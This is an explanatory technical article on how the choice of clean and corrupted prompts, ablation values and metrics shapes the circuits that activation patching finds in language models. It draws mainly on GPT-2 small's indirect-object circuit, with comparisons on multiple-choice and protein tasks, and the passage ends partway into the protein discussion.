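# How the choice of prompts and counterfactual inputs shapes the circuits found in language models

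## What a circuit is and how patching finds one

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal computations produce its behavior. Much of this research concerns circuits. A circuit is a small part of a network that, according to the researchers who found it, carries out one narrow task, such as making a verb agree with its subject. The idea began with image-recognition networks, where Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, looked for understandable algorithms in the connections between neurons. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, extended the approach to language models, starting with toy models of at most two layers.

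To find a circuit in a language model, researchers write a set of prompts on which the model shows the behaviour and an altered version of each prompt. They run the model on both, swap parts of one run with parts of the other, and see how the output changes. They choose both sets of prompts, and different choices can lead to different circuits in the same model. It is often hard to tell whether such a difference comes from the model or the method, and judging this requires knowing exactly what the procedure measures.

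### The parts of a transformer

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Most current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes a transformer in terms of its residual stream, a running total with one vector for each position in the text. Each vector starts as the embedding of the token at that position, a list of numbers that represents the token. Each layer then computes something from the stream and adds the result back to it.

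The components that add to the stream are attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. An attention head moves information between positions by taking a weighted mix of vectors from the current and earlier positions and adding a transformed version to the stream at the current one. Vectors called queries and keys set the weights, and vectors called values supply the content. An MLP layer is a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. At the end, the unembedding matrix turns the stream into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

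Circuit studies usually measure behaviour by the logit difference, the logit of the correct token minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", this could be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". A component that raises the logits of all cities equally doesn't change the difference. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this metric most, partly because components add to the residual stream and so contribute roughly additively to the logit difference. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. But the logit difference can rise just because the wrong token's logit falls, so a patch that damages the model indiscriminately can look like an improvement.

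### A circuit as part of a graph

The residual stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier components, as Elhage and colleagues point out. One can therefore draw the model as a graph in which the nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, and an edge runs from each component to every later component that receives its output. The graph is large even for a small model. GPT-2 small, the usual subject of circuit studies, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports that its graph has 32,491 edges. The count is high because each component connects directly to all later layers, and because the query, key and value inputs of a head count as separate destinations.

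A circuit is a subgraph of this graph, but definitions vary beyond that. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) call a circuit a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. They found the best-known example, which picks the right name to complete a sentence. Hanna and colleagues ask for the minimal subgraph that behaves like the whole model on the task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) require only a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance, and they acknowledge that the result then depends on the method. This last definition allows several right answers, whereas "the minimal subgraph" suggests there is only one. It is also closer to what most studies test, since few of them check that no smaller subgraph would work.

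Hanna and colleagues define a task as a set of paired clean and corrupted prompts together with a metric. For subject–verb agreement, the clean prompt might be "The keys on the cabinet" and the corrupted prompt "The key on the cabinet", with a metric that compares "are" and "is". The corrupted prompts are thus part of the task's definition, although descriptions of a circuit often mention only the clean ones.

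### Three runs and two directions

Activation patching replaces a component's activation in one run with its activation from another run and measures how the output changes. It derives from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for studying how an intervention affects an outcome through intermediate variables. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to gender bias in language models, with neurons and attention heads as the intermediate variables.

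Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, lay the procedure out as three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model receives "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher stores its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model receives "The Colosseum is in", and the researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model receives the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the activation of one component with the value stored from the clean run. Everything after that component is computed afresh.

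If the answer moves from "Rome" back towards "Paris", the component matters for telling the two landmarks apart. Zhang and Nanda divide the gain in logit difference by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. The researcher then repeats the third run for each component of interest.

This version, called "denoising", restores the behaviour. The reverse, called "noising", runs the model on the clean prompt and inserts corrupted activations to see which ones destroy the behaviour. Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to keep it.

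Heimersheim and Nanda show with a simple case that the two directions of patching, restoring and corrupting, can find different components. If a component C needs input from both A and B, restoring A alone doesn't recover the behaviour, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting either one breaks it. If C needs only one of the two, corrupting A alone changes nothing, because B still provides the input, but restoring either one is enough to recover the behaviour. Real models contain both arrangements, since some heads depend on earlier heads and some "backup" heads take over when another head fails.

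Restoring a late component also restores the effects of earlier ones. In another hypothetical circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda, the model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", since its clean activation already contains the result of the head's copying. Restoring only the head does nothing. A researcher who only restored activations would miss the head, while one who destroyed them one at a time would find both components.

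### From one pair of prompts to an importance score

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write the effect of a patch as a score. For a component or edge $e$, a clean prompt $x$ and a corrupted prompt $x_{\text{corr}}$,

$$S(e, x, x_{\text{corr}}) = Y(x, M_e(x_{\text{corr}})) - Y(x, M_e(x)).$$

Here $M_e(x)$ is the activation of $e$ on prompt $x$, and $Y(x, m)$ is the output metric when the model receives $x$ and the researcher holds $e$ at $m$. The first term is the patched output, and the second is the clean output, because holding $e$ at its clean value changes nothing. The formula describes the destroying direction, so a component that helps the model reach the right answer gets a negative score when the metric is a logit difference.

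A single pair of prompts says little about a task, so researchers want the score for a whole population of pairs:

$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\, x_{\text{corr}}) \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[S(e, x, x_{\text{corr}})\right].$$

In practice, researchers estimate $\mu_e$ by averaging over a finite dataset. $\mathcal{D}$ is the joint distribution of clean and corrupted prompts, which specifies which clean prompts occur, how often, and which corrupted prompt accompanies each of them. Because $\mathcal{D}$ is part of the definition of $\mu_e$, changing the corruption scheme, the rule that produces the corrupted prompts, changes the quantity being estimated. Its value can therefore change even if the clean prompts and the model stay the same. Méloux and colleagues, whose experiments found circuits to be unstable under small changes in the data, write that importance is "not a fixed property of the component".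 Averaging also hides how the effect varies across pairs, since a mean score of −0.3 may come from an effect of −0.3 on every pair or from an effect of −3 on one pair in ten and none on the rest.

Several methods automate the selection of edges, the step that turns scores into a circuit. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduces ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), which works backwards from the output and gives one edge at a time its corrupted activation. ACDC permanently deletes the edge if this widens the gap between the circuit's output distribution and the full model's by less than a set threshold. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) presents edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effects of all edges together by multiplying each edge's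 change in activation by the gradient of the metric. EAP-IG, from Hanna and colleagues, averages that gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean input. Both EAP and EAP-IG then select edges by the size of their scores.

The gradient estimates take little compute, since EAP needs only two forward passes and one backward pass for the whole graph, but they can be rough. On a task of completing Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation between estimated and exact effects, with an R² of 0.27. Even so, attribution methods were among the best at locating circuits in *MIB*, a benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025). With all of these methods, the researcher supplies the clean and corrupted sets of prompts, so a faster or more exact search only gets closer to the answer that those sets define.

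### Ablation values and faithfulness

Researchers test a candidate circuit by removing everything else in the model. They replace each removed activation with another value, called the ablation value, for which there are four common choices.

Zero ablation replaces a component's activation with zeros. This is the simplest choice, but Wang and colleagues object that zero is arbitrary, since later components may rely on the average activation as a constant offset. Noise ablation adds random noise to the token embeddings and uses the resulting activations. Mean ablation uses the component's average activation over some dataset. Resampling uses its activation from a corrupted prompt, as in patching. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, consider means and resampling more principled because zeros and noise can push the model far outside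 its usual range of activations. Conmy and colleagues prefer resampling to means, citing the argument that averages also take the model away from activations it could really have. Hanna and colleagues consider averages a reasonable substitute for resampling and expect them to give similar results.

Zero ablation removes everything a component outputs, while mean and resample ablation remove only the information that varies across the dataset and keep whatever is constant. The choice of dataset therefore determines what they can remove. For example, if every prompt calls for a name, replacing a head's output with its mean over those prompts erases the specific name but keeps the information that it is a name.

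Faithfulness is the degree to which the model's behaviour survives such an ablation. For a circuit made of edges, Hanna and colleagues set the input of each node $v$ to

$$\sum_{e=(u,v)} \left[\, i_e\, z_u + (1 - i_e)\, z'_u \,\right],$$

where $i_e$ is 1 if the edge $e$ from node $u$ belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not, $z_u$ is the output of $u$ in the current run, and $z'_u$ is its output on the corrupted prompt. Information that is specific to the clean prompt can then reach the output only through the circuit. Restoring the circuit's nodes inside a corrupted run is a looser test, as Miller and colleagues note, because the clean signal can also travel along edges that the circuit leaves out.

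To compare circuits across tasks, Mueller and colleagues use a normalised ratio:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

In this formula, $m$ is the metric, $C$ the model with only the circuit intact, $N$ the full model, and $\varnothing$ the model with every component ablated. A value of 0 means the circuit recovers nothing beyond the fully ablated model, and 1 means it matches the full model. With resampling, $m(\varnothing)$ is the full model's score on the corrupted prompt. The corrupted prompt therefore affects the ratio in two ways, by supplying the replacement activations and by setting the zero point of the scale. The value can exceed 1, for instance when a circuit omits components that make the correct answer less likely.

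### Patching shows only what differs between the prompts

Patching can detect a component only if its activation differs between the clean and the corrupted prompt. If the activation is the same on both, $M_e(x)$ equals $M_e(x_{\text{corr}})$, the two terms in the score $S$ cancel, and the score is zero, however much the output depends on that component.

Researchers often choose the second prompt to isolate one piece of information in the first. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in", which contains several pieces: the text is English, the landmark is the Colosseum, and the sentence states a location. Patching in activations from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates where the model represents the language, and patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates where it handles the landmark. They also warn that patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader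 of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but misses components that the swap doesn't affect, such as any that establish that the answer is a country.

As an invented example, let the model's output, the logit of "Germany", equal $2a + 3b$, where $a$ represents "the answer is a country" and $b$ represents "the leader is Merkel". On the Merkel prompt both are 1, so the output is 5. On the Biden prompt the answer is still a country, so $a$ stays at 1, but $b$ drops to 0 and the output drops to 2. The table shows the effect of intervening on one component during the clean run.

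| Intervention on the clean run | $a$ | $b$ | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 5 | – |
| Patch $a$ from the Biden prompt | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Patch $b$ from the Biden prompt | 1 | 0 | 2 | −3 |
| Set $a$ to zero | 0 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Set $b$ to zero | 1 | 0 | 2 | −3 |

Patching gives $a$ no importance, while zero ablation gives it two thirds of the importance of $b$. Both results are correct, because zero ablation measures how much each contributes to the output of 5, and patching measures how much each contributes to the difference in output between the Merkel and Biden prompts.

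The dataset-level score also depends on the corrupted prompts. Suppose half of them read "Joe Biden was born in the year", so that the answer is no longer a country and $a$ is 0. The score of $a$ is then −2 on those pairs and 0 on the others, so it averages −1, although the coefficient of $a$ in the model is still 2.

The ablation value also changes a circuit's faithfulness. If a circuit contains only $b$, resampling $a$ from the Biden prompt leaves $a$ at 1, so the circuit's output is 5 and its faithfulness is (5 − 2)/(5 − 2) = 1. With zero ablation, the output falls to 3 and the faithfulness is (3 − 0)/(5 − 0) = 0.6. A researcher who required 85% of the model's performance would accept the circuit under resampling and reject it under zero ablation.

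Even zero ablation can miss $a$, depending on the metric. If $a$ adds 2 to the logit of "America" as well as to that of "Germany", then the logit difference between "Germany" and "America" on the Merkel prompt is 3 both before and after a researcher sets $a$ to zero. So whether the step that makes the answer a country belongs in the circuit depends on whether the researcher counts it as part of the task. Mueller and colleagues hold that the corrupted prompt largely defines the task, so their benchmark fixes in advance which corrupted prompts go with each clean one.

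## Which heads appear when different names are changed in the indirect-object task

Wang and colleagues found a circuit in GPT-2 small that performs indirect object identification. The model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Researchers write IO for the indirect object, S1 and S2 for the first and second mentions of the subject, John, and END for the last token, where the model makes its prediction. A researcher can corrupt the prompt by changing the name at IO, S1 or S2, and the choice strongly affects which heads look important.

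### The task and the 26 heads

Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates, such as "Then, [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]. [B] gave a [OBJECT] to [A]", and from versions with the first two names swapped. They filled the slots from lists of 100 English first names and 20 common words for places and objects. Each name, place and object is a single token, so prompts from the same template line up token by token. Over 100,000 prompts, the average logit difference between IO and S was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model gave IO a higher probability than S in 99.3% of cases, and IO's average probability was 49%.

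According to Wang and colleagues, the model finds all the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice and outputs the remaining name. They attribute these three steps to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they sort into seven classes. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, with both heads and layers numbered from zero.

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At S2, attend to S1 and signal the repetition |
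| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy the subject's name to the token after S1 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At S2, attend to the token after S1 and signal the repetition by this second route |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At END, pass the signal on and turn the Name Movers' attention away from the subject |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At END, attend to the remaining name and raise its logit |
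| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | At END, attend to the remaining name and lower its logit |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over when the Name Movers are missing |

In the example, the Duplicate Token and Induction heads act at the second "John" (S2) and write information about the position of the first. The S-Inhibition heads act at END and place about half of their attention on S2, on average. They move this information into the queries of the Name Movers, which then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

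Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the logits with path patching. This variant of activation patching replaces a head's output only along its direct paths to a chosen target, such as the logits or the queries of a later head. The researchers found the Backup Name Movers only after removing all three Name Movers at once. The logit difference fell by just 5%, and a second search in the altered model revealed other heads doing the same job. They suspect that this redundancy comes from dropout, the random disabling of parts of the network during training.

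The search covered only attention heads, because no other component moves information between positions, and it left all MLP layers in place. Removing any single MLP layer other than the first had little effect, but removing all of those layers together lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the model preferred "John". The 26 heads therefore need the MLPs to do the task, and the study doesn't explain what the MLPs contribute.

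### Why the averages come from sentences with three unrelated names

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the activation of each head outside it with that head's mean over a second set of sentences, called the ABC distribution. These sentences use the same templates but have three unrelated names in the three name positions, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". No name occurs twice, so the sentence has no single plausible indirect object.

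The mean over ABC sentences contains no signal that a name is repeated. Averaging over the task's own prompts would have removed too little, because each of those prompts repeats a name. A Duplicate Token head signals the repetition on all of them, so its mean still contains that signal. If the template also fixes the order of the names, the mean even retains which of the first two names recurs. Replacing the head's output with its mean over the task's prompts could therefore leave the rest of the model with much of the information it needs.

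Wang and colleagues also computed a separate mean for each template. The third token of "Then, John and Mary" is a name, whereas the third token of "After the lunch, John and Mary" is "lunch". An average over both would mix activations from different grammatical roles, and inserting it would disrupt the model's processing of the sentence as well as of the names. With separate means, a removed head loses the identity of the names, the fact that one of them recurs and where it first occurred, but keeps the template's grammar and the information that a name comes next. A head that only signals that a name comes next would therefore look dispensable, even if the model relies on it.

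With this ablation, the circuit's logit difference is within 0.46 of the full model's, a faithfulness of 87%, although Miller and colleagues later got other values when they changed details of the ablation. Wang and colleagues also tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. If the circuit contained everything the model uses, both should get worse by the same amount. This happened when Wang and colleagues removed random heads or a whole class, but when they searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads for which the two differed by up to 3.09. So the circuit is missing something, but it is hard to say what because these sets mix heads from several classes.

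### Three corruptions of the same sentence

Zhang and Nanda studied how much the detected heads depend on which names are changed. They used 500 prompts, restored the clean output of one head at a time in the corrupted run, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean over all heads. They corrupted the prompts either by replacing names or by adding random noise to their embeddings. They measured effects with the logit difference, the probability of IO and the KL divergence, which compares the model's whole output distribution with that of the clean run. Combining each corruption with each metric gave six techniques for each choice of names.

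| Prompt | First two names | Third name | Which name recurs | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Mary, John | John | The second | Mary |
| S2 replaced by IO | Mary, John | Mary | The first | John |
| S1 and IO replaced | Alice, Bob | John | None | None |
| All names replaced (ABC) | Alice, Bob | Carol | None | None |

Replacing S2 with IO and measuring the logit difference detected three S-Inhibition heads (7.9, 8.6 and 8.10), the Induction head 5.5, both Negative Name Movers and only one Name Mover, 9.9. None of the six techniques found the other two Name Movers, 9.6 and 10.0, when S2 was corrupted. When S1 and IO were corrupted instead, five of the six techniques found all three Name Movers. The sixth, which replaced names and measured probability, found only 9.9. But none of the six detected any S-Inhibition, Induction or Duplicate Token heads under this corruption.

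When names are replaced and the logit difference is the metric, the two corruptions together detect nine heads, but only three appear in both lists: 9.9 and the two Negative Name Movers. A researcher with only the first list would know how the model suppresses the subject but miss most of the heads that output the answer, while one with only the second would find heads that output the answer but not learn how the model chose it. All nine heads belong to the circuit Wang and colleagues described, so the lists are incomplete but don't contradict each other. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying several choices of tokens for this reason.

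### Identity, position and duplication

The model could be using three facts about the names: which names appear, where the repeated name first appears, and whether any name is repeated. Each corruption changes a different combination of these facts.

Replacing S2 with IO leaves the first mentions of "Mary" and "John" in place, but the repeated name is now "Mary", the first of the two, so the answer becomes "John". If a researcher restores the output of an S-Inhibition head, the Name Movers attend less to "John" and more to "Mary", which is still in the prompt for them to copy. Zhang and Nanda found that restoring the values of the S-Inhibition heads recovered the entire logit difference (1.04 on a scale where 1 is full recovery). Restoring one Name Mover helps less, because the others still copy "John". Heads 9.6 and 10.0 may have had an effect even though they were not detected, since the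 detection threshold depends on the spread of effects over all heads, and a few strong S-Inhibition heads widen that spread and raise the threshold.

Replacing S1 and IO removes "Mary" from the prompt. Restoring an S-Inhibition head still directs the Name Movers away from the second position, but the first position now contains "Alice". Restoring a head can raise the logit of "Mary" only if that head's own clean output already contains the name, which is true of the Name Movers but not of the heads upstream. Zhang and Nanda similarly explain that when the names change but their positions stay fixed, patching shows where the model processes the names themselves.

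This corruption also removes the duplication, since S2 is still "John" but no longer matches an earlier name. The Duplicate Token heads still don't show up, because Zhang and Nanda restored clean activations in a corrupted run, and restoring the signal of repetition doesn't restore the missing name. The signal matters when patching in the opposite direction. Wang and colleagues inserted activations from ABC sentences into the clean run, where "Mary" is available and the model relies on the S-Inhibition heads to choose it over "John". They found both Name Movers and S-Inhibition heads, although ABC sentences differ from Zhang and Nanda's second corruption only in the third name. So the direction of patching affects which heads are found here as much as the names do.

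Heimersheim and Nanda use the same task to advise on choosing corrupted prompts. For exploration, they suggest changing one property at a time to help narrow down what each component tracks. For confirming a finished circuit, they suggest changing everything the circuit is supposed to use. They list replacing all names as the corruption for finding and confirming all relevant components.

Wang and colleagues had separated identity from position in this way for the S-Inhibition heads. They replaced the output of all four heads on the clean prompt with their output on an altered prompt, then measured the logit difference between the original IO and S. The table lists the names in the order they appear in the sentence.

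| Prompt that supplied the S-Inhibition outputs | Repeated name | Its first place | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, John, John (clean) | John | Second | 3.55 |
| Alice, Bob, Bob | A random name | Second | 2.45 |
| John, Mary, Mary | Mary | Second | 1.77 |
| John, Mary, John | John | First | −0.99 |
| Bob, Alice, Bob | A random name | First | −1.96 |
| Mary, John, Mary | Mary | First | −3.16 |

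The results fit a sum of two effects:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\, S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, S_{\text{tok}}.$$

$S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 if the repeated name first appears in its original position and −1 if it first appears in the other position. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 if the repeated name is the original subject, 0 if it is a random name and −1 if it is the original indirect object. Position affects the logit difference more than twice as much as identity does. The average error is 7% of the clean logit difference. The position seems to be relative, because the logit difference stayed the same when the researchers took the outputs from prompts with longer openings but the same distance between S1 and S2.

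The same four heads can therefore look very important or only moderately so. The logit difference falls by 1.10 when new names follow the old pattern (Alice, Bob, Bob), and by 6.71 when IO replaces S2, which reverses both signals. The contrast is sharper for the Duplicate Token and Induction heads. Changing the position reproduced at least 88% of the drop that Wang and colleagues got from patching the S-Inhibition heads, while changing the subject's name but not its position reproduced less than 8%. A study that only replaced names with new ones would have had little reason to include these heads.

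The number of heads found also depends on the test. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of heads whose activations carry the answer from one indirect-object prompt into another when copied across. They tested every subset of the 14 most influential heads of GPT-2 small on 2,048 pairs of prompts. Three heads were enough for a success rate above 0.9, and no single head or pair among all 144 was enough. This is compatible with the 26-head circuit of Wang and colleagues, who looked for the heads that must remain when the others lose their information about the names. A few heads at a bottleneck can redirect the answer while all the others keep working.

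The corruptions may need separate treatment in other models too. In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied a recurrent language model. Their sentences introduce three people, then have two of them give something to the third, whose name the model must supply. They tried five corruptions of the names and reported each separately, arguing that each affects different positions, so an average would make no sense. Layers 0 and 39 had the largest effects. Results for whole layers are much coarser than a list of heads and can hide differences of the kind Zhang and Nanda found.

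### A later meaning of "ABC"

Wang and colleagues replaced all three names in their ABC corruption, but many recent studies use "ABC" for a different corruption. The benchmark of Mueller and colleagues replaces only S2 with a third name, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Bob gave a drink to". *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) does the same and describes it as the canonical ABC variant of Wang and colleagues.

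Both versions remove the duplication, but the newer one leaves "Mary" and "John" in their original places, so the model can still copy either name but has no information favoring one. If a researcher restores a clean signal that John is the repeated name, the Name Movers can attend to "Mary", which is absent from the original ABC sentences. A component that only records which name is in which position in the first clause has the same activation on the clean prompt and the newer corrupted one, so patching it has no effect, though it could have one with the original version. Two papers may therefore report different "ABC circuits" for GPT-2 small without their results conflicting.

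*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also corrupts prompts for this task by replacing S2 with the IO name. It scores edges or components by the log-probability of the correct answer instead of the logit difference, which is a second departure from Wang and colleagues. The logit difference compares the correct name only with the subject's name, while the log-probability compares it with every token in the vocabulary.

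### The contrast inside the logit difference

The logit difference cancels whatever raises both candidate answers equally, as with the cities in the Eiffel Tower example. Here it cancels the effect of any head that favours names in general, and Zhang and Nanda hold that such a head doesn't belong in the circuit. But a corruption may change that head's output, and a metric based on "Mary" alone would then detect the head.

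Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit of every name on the clean prompt, plus another 1 to "Mary", and adds only 1 to every name on the corrupted prompt. Restoring its clean output raises the logit of "Mary" by 2 and that of "John" by 1. The head scores 2 when measured by the logit of "Mary" alone and 1 when measured by the logit difference, which counts only the part of the effect that favours Mary over John.

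GPT-2 small gives the indirect object an average probability of only 49%. Since it rarely prefers the subject to the indirect object, most of the remaining probability must go to words other than the two names. The logit difference between the names ignores how the model chooses between the indirect object and those other words, so a circuit found with it explains only how the model chooses between the two names, given that it will produce one of them.

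Probability also reflects that competition, but it can miss heads that work against the right answer. After Zhang and Nanda replaced S2 by IO, the original IO had a probability of about 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. Negative Name Mover 11.10 went undetected because its score of −0.022 did not reach the detection threshold of −0.027. With all three names replaced, the probability was 0.0005, and this metric missed both Negative Name Movers. The logit difference has no lower bound and could still detect them.

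Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, identify heads without a corrupted prompt, using a single run on a single prompt. At each point where the model adds vectors together, their method scores each vector by how close it is to the sum, then follows the high-scoring vectors back from the output. On indirect-object prompts, they recovered most of the heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit, along with several others that were active on nearly every prompt. These extra heads disappeared when they subtracted the results for sentences with three different names (ABC sentences). The extra heads therefore contribute to the prediction in a general way, and the contrast with ABC sentences keeps them out of the published circuit.

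Ferrando and Voita found that the Previous Token heads were about equally important on both kinds of sentence, and conclude that they are not specific to the task. Wang and colleagues include them in the circuit. The two findings are compatible because these heads copy the preceding token whatever the names are. A measure of how much a head contributes therefore gives similar values for both kinds of sentence, while patching detects that the copied name has changed. Ferrando and Voita's scores are not causal, and in the benchmark of Mueller and colleagues, circuits built from these scores reproduced GPT-2 small's behaviour on this task much less closely than circuits from edge attribution patching. But the benchmark ablates with corrupted prompts, which favours methods that use the same contrast.

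## Different corruptions of the same multiple-choice and protein tasks

Changing different names exposed different heads of the indirect-object circuit, but researchers could check each list of heads against a known circuit. Two studies compare corruption schemes on tasks without a known circuit. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, argue that a common way of corrupting multiple-choice questions leads to circuits that mostly match labels to options. Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Meets Biology*, found that four ways of corrupting a protein sequence lead to largely the same components.

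### Changing the labels, the order or the question

MIB, the benchmark of Mueller and colleagues, includes two multiple-choice tasks. In one, the question is about an object's colour and the prompt states the answer, as in "A box is brown. What color is a box?", so the model only has to pick the right option. The other, ARC, consists of grade-school science questions and requires some knowledge. For both tasks, the corrupted prompts change the symbols that label the options or the order in which they appear. Wu and Barez instead replace the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" and leave the options unchanged.

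The table applies each scheme to a shortened ARC question.

| Prompt | Question | Options | Position of the right option | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Two girls pull a rope in opposite directions with equal force. What happens? | (A) One girl moves (B) Neither moves (C) The rope sags (D) The rope breaks | Second | B |
| Labels changed | Same | (1) One girl moves (2) Neither moves (3) The rope sags (4) The rope breaks | Second | 2 |
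| Order changed | Same | (A) The rope sags (B) One girl moves (C) The rope breaks (D) Neither moves | Fourth | D |
| Question replaced | Which is the most possible answer? | As in the clean prompt | Undetermined | Undetermined |

When only the labels change, the model still has to work out that neither girl moves and that this is the second option. Patching should therefore largely miss the components that work this out and find those that turn "second option" into "B". Wu and Barez write that circuits found this way contain mainly edges for matching labels, and few for reasoning about the question or recalling facts. They base this argument on the design of the prompts, not on a comparison of circuits.

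Another experiment by Mueller and colleagues makes the argument plausible. They hypothesised that models first compute the position of the right option and then look up its label. To test this, they copied part of an activation from one prompt into another whose right option had a different position and label. If that part encodes the position, the model should output whichever label the receiving prompt has at the other prompt's correct position, and if it encodes the label, the model should output the other prompt's correct label. They trained a method to find the relevant directions in the activations. In the best layer of Gemma-2 2B, the model gave the output predicted for position in 96% of cases on the colour questions and 88% on the easier ARC questions. The figures for the label were 100% and 94%. Position and label are therefore at least partly separate in this model, and changing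 only the labels does not change the position.

Wu and Barez's criticism is weaker when the corruption changes the order of the options, because the model then has to find the right option in a different place. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses this corruption for both tasks.

The choice of metric also favours label matching. Mueller and colleagues compare the logit of the original answer with that of the corrupted prompt's answer, "B" with "2" in the example. A component that raises the logits of all letters relative to all digits would therefore count as important. Wu and Barez compare "B" with the average of "A", "C" and "D", which cancels that effect.

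### What the circuits contain after the question is replaced

Wu and Barez state that their circuits capture the interactions between question and options, since only the clean prompt contains those interactions. The circuits should also include some label matching, because an edge that carries "B" to the output will change when the prompt no longer supports choosing the second option. Any preference based on the options alone cancels out.

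A model can strongly prefer the right option even without the question. For one marketing question, the probability of the right option exceeded the average of the wrong ones by 0.96 with the question and by 0.53 without it. For another, the margin was 0.17 with the question and 0.39 without it, so the question made the model do worse. Wu and Barez point to position bias, a tendency to favour options in certain places, as one reason a model can score well without the question. A circuit found with this corruption explains what the question adds to the answer, which may be only part of why the model gives it.

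Such cases also upset the usual faithfulness ratio, because its denominator becomes very small or negative. Wu and Barez therefore use normalised deviation faithfulness (NDF):

$$\text{NDF}(C) = 1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{m(N) - m(C)}{m(N) - m(N')}\right|,\ 1\right).$$

Here $m(N)$ and $m(N')$ are the full model's scores on the clean and corrupted prompts, and $m(C)$ is the circuit's score. NDF is 1 when the circuit's score matches the model's clean score, and 0 when it is off by at least the gap between the model's two scores. In one example, the model scored −0.04 on the clean prompt and −0.16 on the corrupted one, while the circuit scored 0.10. The usual ratio is above 2, but NDF is 0 because the circuit is off by 0.14 and the gap is 0.12.

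Wu and Barez looked for a separate circuit for each question. They had GPT-4o write nine paraphrases of the question and scored the edges with EAP-IG on all ten versions. They then built a circuit from each set of scores and kept the one with the highest NDF on the original question. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 386,713 edges, circuits of 5,000 edges (1.3%) reached an average NDF of about 0.6 on exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. EAP-IG on the original question alone needed about 200,000 edges to do as well. In the larger Llama-3-8B-Instruct, circuits of 5,000 edges reached 0.4.

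Keeping the best of ten circuits raises the score, but it can't explain most of the result. The best of ten random circuits stayed near 0.2 on astronomy questions until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges. The edges left over after removing a circuit also scored only 0.1 to 0.2. A useless circuit therefore scores somewhat above zero. A score of 0.6 is well above that level, but a circuit with that score is still far from fully accounting for the answer.

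The selected edges also vary when the corruption scheme stays the same. For one indirect-object prompt, Wu and Barez compared seven circuits of 500 edges each: one averaged over the whole dataset, one from the prompt itself, and five from variants of the prompt. Only 66 edges appeared in all seven. Differences between circuits found with two corruption schemes would have to be larger than this variation to be strong evidence that the schemes caused them.

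### Four ways to corrupt a protein repeat

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, using a different letter for each of the 20 standard amino acids. Protein language models learn to fill in hidden letters using the sequence on both sides. Many proteins contain the same segment twice, sometimes with a few letters changed by mutation. Pomerants and colleagues hid one letter in one of the two copies. A model can recover it by finding the matching position in the other copy.

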